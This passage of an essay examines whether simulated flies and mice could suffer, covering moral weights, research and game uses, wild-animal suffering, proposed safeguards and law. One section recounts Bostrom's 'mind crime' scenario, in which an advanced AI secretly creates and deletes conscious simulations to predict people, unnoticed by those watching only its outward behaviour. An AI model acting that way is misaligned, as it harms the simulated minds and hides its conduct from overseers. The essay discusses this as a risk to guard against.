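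The argument is appealing because of the numbers involved. If there are 10^19 insects and 8 billion humans, insects together matter between 1% and 100% as much as humanity only if each insect has a moral weight between 8 × 10^−12 and 8 × 10^−10. Even the linear rule gives a fly a weight about 2,400 times the upper limit. Someone who chose a weight in this range because the result was comfortable would be basing how much it matters when one insect burns on how many insects exist. If biologists found that there were a thousand times fewer insects than they had thought, that person would presumably have to raise the weight of each.

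But a person can be moderate without choosing a weight in that range. If she thinks insects might matter enormously or might not matter at all, she can divide her effort between the two views, much as a parliament divides seats among parties. Insects would then get a moderate share of her effort, even though she doesn't take seriously any view on which they matter moderately. She can add that people who follow one argument to its extreme don't have a reliably better moral record than people who balance several.

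The usual objection to dividing effort between views is that it conflicts with maximizing expected value. If there is a 50% chance that insects matter 10,000 times as much as humans and a 50% chance that they don't matter at all, they matter 5,000 times as much in expectation, so they should come first. But this calculation takes human welfare as the fixed unit. A similar calculation with insect welfare as the unit can put humans first, which is an example of the two-envelopes problem. Dividing effort avoids having to choose a unit, but the shares depend on how one counts the views and how much confidence each deserves.

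The argument that insects matter either hugely or not at all starts from an existing population, but the number of simulated insects isn't fixed. One graphics processor can run fewer than 200 point-neuron flies. The undecided person gives each fly a 0.12% chance of being sentient. On that estimate, under the equal-weight rule, 200 flies suffering constantly and as badly as a fly can would hold about a quarter as much expected suffering as one human suffering as badly as a human can. Under the linear rule, they would hold less than a millionth as much. She can regard a hobbyist's flies as a minor concern and a planet-sized computer full of them as a possible catastrophe while giving each fly the same weight.

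## Why would anyone run such simulations, and what could limit the suffering in them?

Whether anyone fills a large computer with simulated flies depends on the purpose. Most proposed uses need only animals that behave correctly, or a population that grows and shrinks correctly, and a program can provide either without simulating anything that plausibly feels. A few uses, such as testing a painkiller or preserving nature for its own sake, need animals with an inner life.

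### Laboratory animals in software

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scientists hope that emulations will show how perception, memory and decisions arise from neural circuits, and some people hope for AI systems built more like human minds. Michael Andregg runs Eon Systems, the company that put a simulated fly in a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he lists similar aims: treating brain diseases, discovering the algorithms behind intelligence, and "uploading", or copying a person's mind into a computer.

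The detail a model needs depends on the question. To find out whether a drug damages the liver, a toxicologist needs a model of liver cells. To find out which neurons make a fly start feeding, Shiu and colleagues needed only point neurons. Researchers could simulate how a painkiller quiets the nerves that detect damage without simulating the brain, but some painkillers act largely in the brain. Patients on morphine sometimes say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. A model that could predict this would have to represent whatever makes pain unpleasant. If computationalism is true, the simulated mice in such a model that don't get the drug would probably suffer. Research on depression and chronic pain has the same problem, because a model becomes more useful as it comes closer to having the condition.

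Simulated mice could still reduce suffering by replacing living ones, but they would be much easier to use in large numbers. A laboratory that uses only 20 living mice because each needs a cage and care might run 20,000 simulated ones to get a more precise result. Total suffering would then fall only if each simulated mouse suffered less than a thousandth as much as a living one.

### Games, history and evolution

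A game designer who wants flies in a kitchen needs only a few rules for how they move. But some people want a copy of a real fly's brain, as IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) shows. Minecraft works without a fly's wiring, so the appeal was presumably that the wiring came from a real fly. Tomasik also worries that the monsters players fight in future games might do as much computing as a wild animal's brain, and the player's task would be to hurt them.

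People who reconstruct history would have little reason to give insects brains. A simulation of the Black Death has to model how fast fleas spread the disease, but not what a flea feels. Insect brains would also take a lot of computing. Simulating point-neuron brains for as many insects as live today, over the roughly 400 million years that insects have existed, would take about 2.5 × 10^45 operations. That is at least two billion times Bostrom's estimate for simulating the entire mental history of humankind.

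Someone who wanted to replay evolution might be willing to use that much computing. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could perform that many operations in about 40 minutes, though the run would take far longer because each generation depends on the one before. Most questions about evolution can be studied with much less computing. In Avida, a program that biologists have used since the 1990s, the "organisms" are short pieces of code that copy themselves with occasional errors. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in 2003 to show how complex abilities can evolve from simpler ones, without simulating any neurons.

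A study of how brains or pain evolved would need simulated nervous systems. Even then, natural selection requires only that some creatures leave fewer offspring than others, so a program can delete those creatures instantly instead of starving them. Anyone who wants to learn from evolution's best designs, as Andregg does, can copy an existing brain with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to evolve a new one.

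### Prediction and "mind crime"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a danger he called "mind crime". To predict how people will react, an advanced AI might simulate them in so much detail that the simulated people are conscious. It could create trillions of them, expose them to different situations and delete them once it had learned enough, much as researchers kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. This would happen inside the computer, so people who watched only the AI's outward behaviour might never notice.

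The danger depends on whether the accurate way to predict a mind that takes the least computing has to run the same processes as the mind. Often it doesn't. A friend can guess what you will order for lunch without simulating your brain. Your reaction to an unprecedented situation is harder to predict, because it might depend on memories and habits that no summary includes. An AI that managed farmland would mainly need to predict how many insects there will be and where they will go, which equations and simple rules of movement can often supply. It would need something like an emulation to predict which neurons fire when a beetle tastes a new pesticide.

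In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI applies to a model before running it. The test may reject some harmless models, but it must never approve one that is a person. A version for insects would have to reject every model that might be sentient. Population equations would pass on nearly any theory, but a point-neuron fly would fail if the test allowed for the more generous versions of computationalism. The AI could still make predictions about insects, though they would probably be less detailed.

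### Virtual nature in space

In his argument about space settlement, Tomasik expects most future minds to be artificial, since machines can live in more places than animals can. A civilisation that spreads through space would use some of its computing power to plan and maintain itself, and have some left over for things it values for their own sake. If its members resembled humans, some of them might want virtual wildlife, to visit or just to know that it exists. Simulated animals with lifelike brains could then starve, catch diseases and be eaten in greater numbers than any planet could hold.

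The hobby wouldn't have to be popular to produce many simulated insects. Simulating as many insects as now live on Earth, each with a point-neuron brain, would take about 2 × 10^29 operations per second, so a millionth of the planet-sized computer's capacity could run five million times that many.

People can value nature without valuing simulations of it. Tomasik discusses the chemist Michael Mautner, who wants humanity to spread life through the galaxy and would measure success by the mass of living things multiplied by how long they last. Mautner values life based on DNA and proteins, so a virtual meadow is worth nothing by his measure. His followers would instead send microbes to other planets, where the microbes might eventually evolve into animals that suffer.

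Tourists are also easy to satisfy with shortcuts, because a program can leave out any animal that nobody is looking at. Shortcuts wouldn't satisfy Tomasik's other kind of nature lover, the environmentalist who wants a simulated wilderness to exist without human visitors, because she wants the unobserved animals to be there. How much virtual nature would contain suffering depends largely on how many people think like her and how much computing they control, and there is no good way to estimate either.

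A programmer might agree to leave out the pain. This is easy if she writes a simulated butterfly from scratch, because nothing forces her to include pain. It is harder with a copied brain, which has no variable for pain that she could set to zero. She would have to know which neurons to change and what else they do.

The preprint *The Mousing Problem* (2026) uses three experiments on genetically altered mice to argue that a brain's emotional life depends on how it became intelligent. In one, changing a receptor made mice learn better, but later work found that it also worsened inflammatory pain. In another, a human gene gave mice a larger cortex, more flexible memory and apparently less anxiety. These results suggest that designers could make a capable brain that suffers less, but they might also accidentally make one that suffers more.

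### Are wild insects' lives good or bad?

Tomasik argues in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009) that most wild lives probably aren't good, which makes simulating nature more worrying. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, but in a stable population only about one offspring per parent survives to replace it. Many insects follow the same pattern, so most of those that hatch die within days or weeks. He doubts that such a short life contains enough pleasure to make up for a painful death. Evolution can also do little to make these deaths less painful, because dying comfortably doesn't help an animal that is certain to die leave more offspring.

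Suppose a fly lays 200 eggs that all hatch. Two of the young live for 30 days and the rest for three, and each spends its last hour dying. Together they have about 15,500 ordinary hours and 200 hours of dying. If the ordinary hours are mildly pleasant, their lives are bad on the whole only if an hour of dying is nearly 80 times as bad as an ordinary hour is good. Someone who imagines being eaten alive may find that plausible. If the ordinary hours are neutral, any pain at death makes their lives bad on the whole.

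In 1995 Yew-Kwang Ng assumed that feelings use energy and argued mathematically that suffering outweighs enjoyment when failures outnumber successes. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the proof.

A simplified version of the model shows what is at stake. Suppose N animals fail for every one that succeeds. Each failure brings suffering of intensity s, and each success brings enjoyment of intensity e. The gap between them, s + e, has to be large enough to motivate the animal, and a feeling of intensity x uses x^k units of energy, where k is greater than 1. Evolution saves energy by making the common failures mild and the rare successes intense. The cheapest combination gives

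total suffering / total enjoyment = N^((k−2)/(k−1))

If N is 1,000, there is 32 times as much suffering as enjoyment when k is 3, equal amounts when k is 2, and 1,000 times as much enjoyment as suffering when k is 1.5. Nobody has measured k, or shown that feelings use energy in this way, so we can't use the model to work out whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

Tomasik himself raises other doubts. Many of the young may die before they can feel anything. Constant stress uses energy, so there is some evolutionary pressure against it. A short-lived animal may also suffer less from an injury because it has less of a future to protect. But an animal's struggle to stay alive is poor evidence that its life is good, since animals without a will to live would have died out whatever they felt. It seems reasonable to conclude that nobody knows whether suffering outweighs pleasure in insects'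 lives, although a great many insects die young.

A simulation reproduces that balance only if it copies the whole life cycle. A programmer who wants butterflies in a virtual meadow can create adults and skip the hundreds of caterpillars that would have died. She can also delete each butterfly before a bird catches it. Including all of nature's early deaths would be a deliberate choice and would take more computing.

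### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have any mental property that the original has, and treat it accordingly. If a procedure would be too painful for a living mouse, they shouldn't perform it on an emulated one. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* describes how researchers might apply this by giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. A simulated painkiller could in principle be better than a real one, because a programmer can quiet chosen neurons without affecting the rest of the body.

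Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes another of Sandberg's arguments, that pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's tail. This is a reason to behave well even if the emulated mouse feels nothing. The argument applies less well to an automated program that runs a million trials overnight, since nobody has a cruel impulse while they run.

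The rule works best for mammals, because laboratories already have standards for them. For a simulated insect, it would require only the minimal standards that apply to living insects. According to an article on the news site MacSurfer, an emulated worm or insect would raise little legal or moral concern, since even the strictest laboratories place few limits on experiments with invertebrates.

It is also unclear how close a program must be to an animal for the rule to apply. Researchers trained a network with a roundworm's wiring to move a fly's body, and someone applying the rule could compare it with a worm, a fly or neither. The painkillers would be hard to provide, since a fly simulated with point neurons has no chemistry for a drug to act on. A programmer would have to choose which neurons to silence without knowing which of them, if any, produce suffering.

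A researcher can stop a simulation at any moment and restore an earlier state, a protection that a living animal can't have. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it remain, and whether repeatedly deleting copies is disrespectful. If the concern is suffering, though, stopping a painful run early is better than letting it continue.

### Creating only minds that people can read

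The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent to prevent suffering in digital minds. It permits an advanced digital system only if people can know roughly what it feels.

The access comes from a variation on Chalmers's argument about replacing a brain with chips. Suppose the woman with a toothache would have very different experiences once her whole brain was made of chips. Then at some stage of the replacement, swapping at most a tenth of her brain would have changed her experience noticeably. If surgeons installed a switch at that stage and flipped it back and forth, her pain would come and go, but she would keep saying that nothing had changed, because her brain would work in the same way throughout. Saad and Bradley find this implausible in a rational person, and conclude that the chip brain's experiences must be similar to the original's.

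This proposal would therefore permit only systems that one could reach from an ordinary human brain by small steps of this kind. Operators would monitor these systems for the signs that accompany suffering in humans, including patterns of brain activity. To prevent suffering, they could keep painful stimuli away from a system or change how it processes them. They couldn't simply remove the parts that produce pain, because the system would no longer match a normal human brain, and they would lose this basis for knowing what it feels.

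No series of such steps leads from a human to a fly. One could start from a living fly instead, but that would show at most that the simulated fly feels roughly what a living fly feels, and nobody knows what that is. Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the argument relies on a person who would notice if her pain came and went.

The strategy might not apply to simulated flies. Saad and Bradley restrict it to advanced systems, meaning those with a serious chance of being conscious. They leave open exactly where the line falls, but they exclude anything sold in an ordinary electronics shop, so a fly model on a home computer seems to be exempt. If the model did count as advanced, the strategy would forbid it completely, because the model can't pass the test.

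### A moratorium, and flies that anyone can run

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that nobody understands suffering well enough to avoid creating it, and that if researchers created a suffering system by mistake, copying it could quickly multiply the suffering. Researchers could use the time to work out what suffering is and which systems are capable of it.

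A ban could stop a company from simulating a mouse in detail, but it would be much harder to apply to a simulated fly. Someone who runs a point-neuron model usually isn't trying to create consciousness, and can sincerely say the risk is negligible. The sceptic from earlier, using made-up probabilities, put it at one in four million. A ban on every risk that small would stop a lot of ordinary computing, but a ban on only serious risks would probably permit the fly.

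Enforcement would be harder still, because no regulator could find everyone who runs such a simulation at home. The wiring maps are free to download. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an attempt to rebuild Eon's demonstration from published data. Its writer admits to knowing little about the connectome and disliking the programming language involved, and let an AI tool write much of the code.

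The largest totals of suffering would be easier to control because they would require large data centres, which governments can find by their electricity use. A data centre with 100,000 graphics processors could run nearly 20 million point-neuron flies. If the flies suffered constantly and as badly as flies can, then at the undecided person's 0.12% chance of sentience, their expected suffering would equal that of 24,000 humans under the equal-weight rule, or 33 under the square-root rule. Regulating large data centres could prevent totals like these, though it would miss every hobbyist.

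### What the law covers

The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. The main American animal welfare law covers some warm-blooded animals but leaves out rats and mice bred for research. A separate American policy protects all live vertebrates, but only at institutions that receive federal health funding. None of these rules covers computer programs, or even living fruit flies, so ethics committees that follow them have no duty to review experiments on simulated flies or mice.

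The law encourages researchers to use simulations. Animal research rules in many countries follow three principles: replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine procedures to cause less pain. Computer models count as replacements, and the European directive requires scientists to avoid using live animals when a satisfactory alternative is available. This makes sense for today's models, but if an emulated mouse could suffer, a committee might approve the switch as humane without considering what happens to the emulated mice.

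*The Mousing Problem* claims that no legal or ethical framework covers creating, purely as a means to an end, something that can suffer. That seems right about animal research law but too strong about ethics, since Sandberg proposed his rule 12 years earlier. Sandberg also called for a code of ethics for virtual laboratory animals in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015). *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) examines how vulnerable conscious emulations would be, which bears on what institutions they would need to protect them. Gizmodo quotes a passage in which Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe disabilities and adds that they would have no political lobby and no representative on an ethics committee.

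### What the people building emulations have said

Eon has discussed its fly's welfare more directly than most. Andregg calls the fly "a real uploaded animal" and says nobody knows what it experiences, but the company takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something. He promises to give it a rich environment instead of "just a test box", and says anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings it creates.

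Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), suggests that a richer environment would make little difference to this fly. It describes the activity in the fly's visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The fly also has almost no internal states such as hunger, so it is hard to see how a bare box could deprive it of anything, as it might a living fly.

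In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that the fly's brain model only switches on walking and grooming routines built into the body. The foundation wants developers to show that the neurons in an emulation fire in the same patterns as those in a living animal, including when the animal isn't performing a task. Such tests would also help with welfare, because monitoring a simulated animal for signs of suffering is pointless if its internal activity doesn't match the original's.

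Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* asks whether an emulation has moral status and who is responsible for its wellbeing, and says people must answer both questions before the technology matures. Its summary focuses on human minds, with themes such as personal identity and fair access, and doesn't mention animals. Linssen and Koene, who both work at the foundation, also raise moral status in connection with the human brain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025). Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics out of their technical review.

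Animals will probably be simulated first. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is, but its two March 2026 posts contain no plan for giving a simulated mouse painkillers, watching it for signs of distress or deciding when to stop a run.
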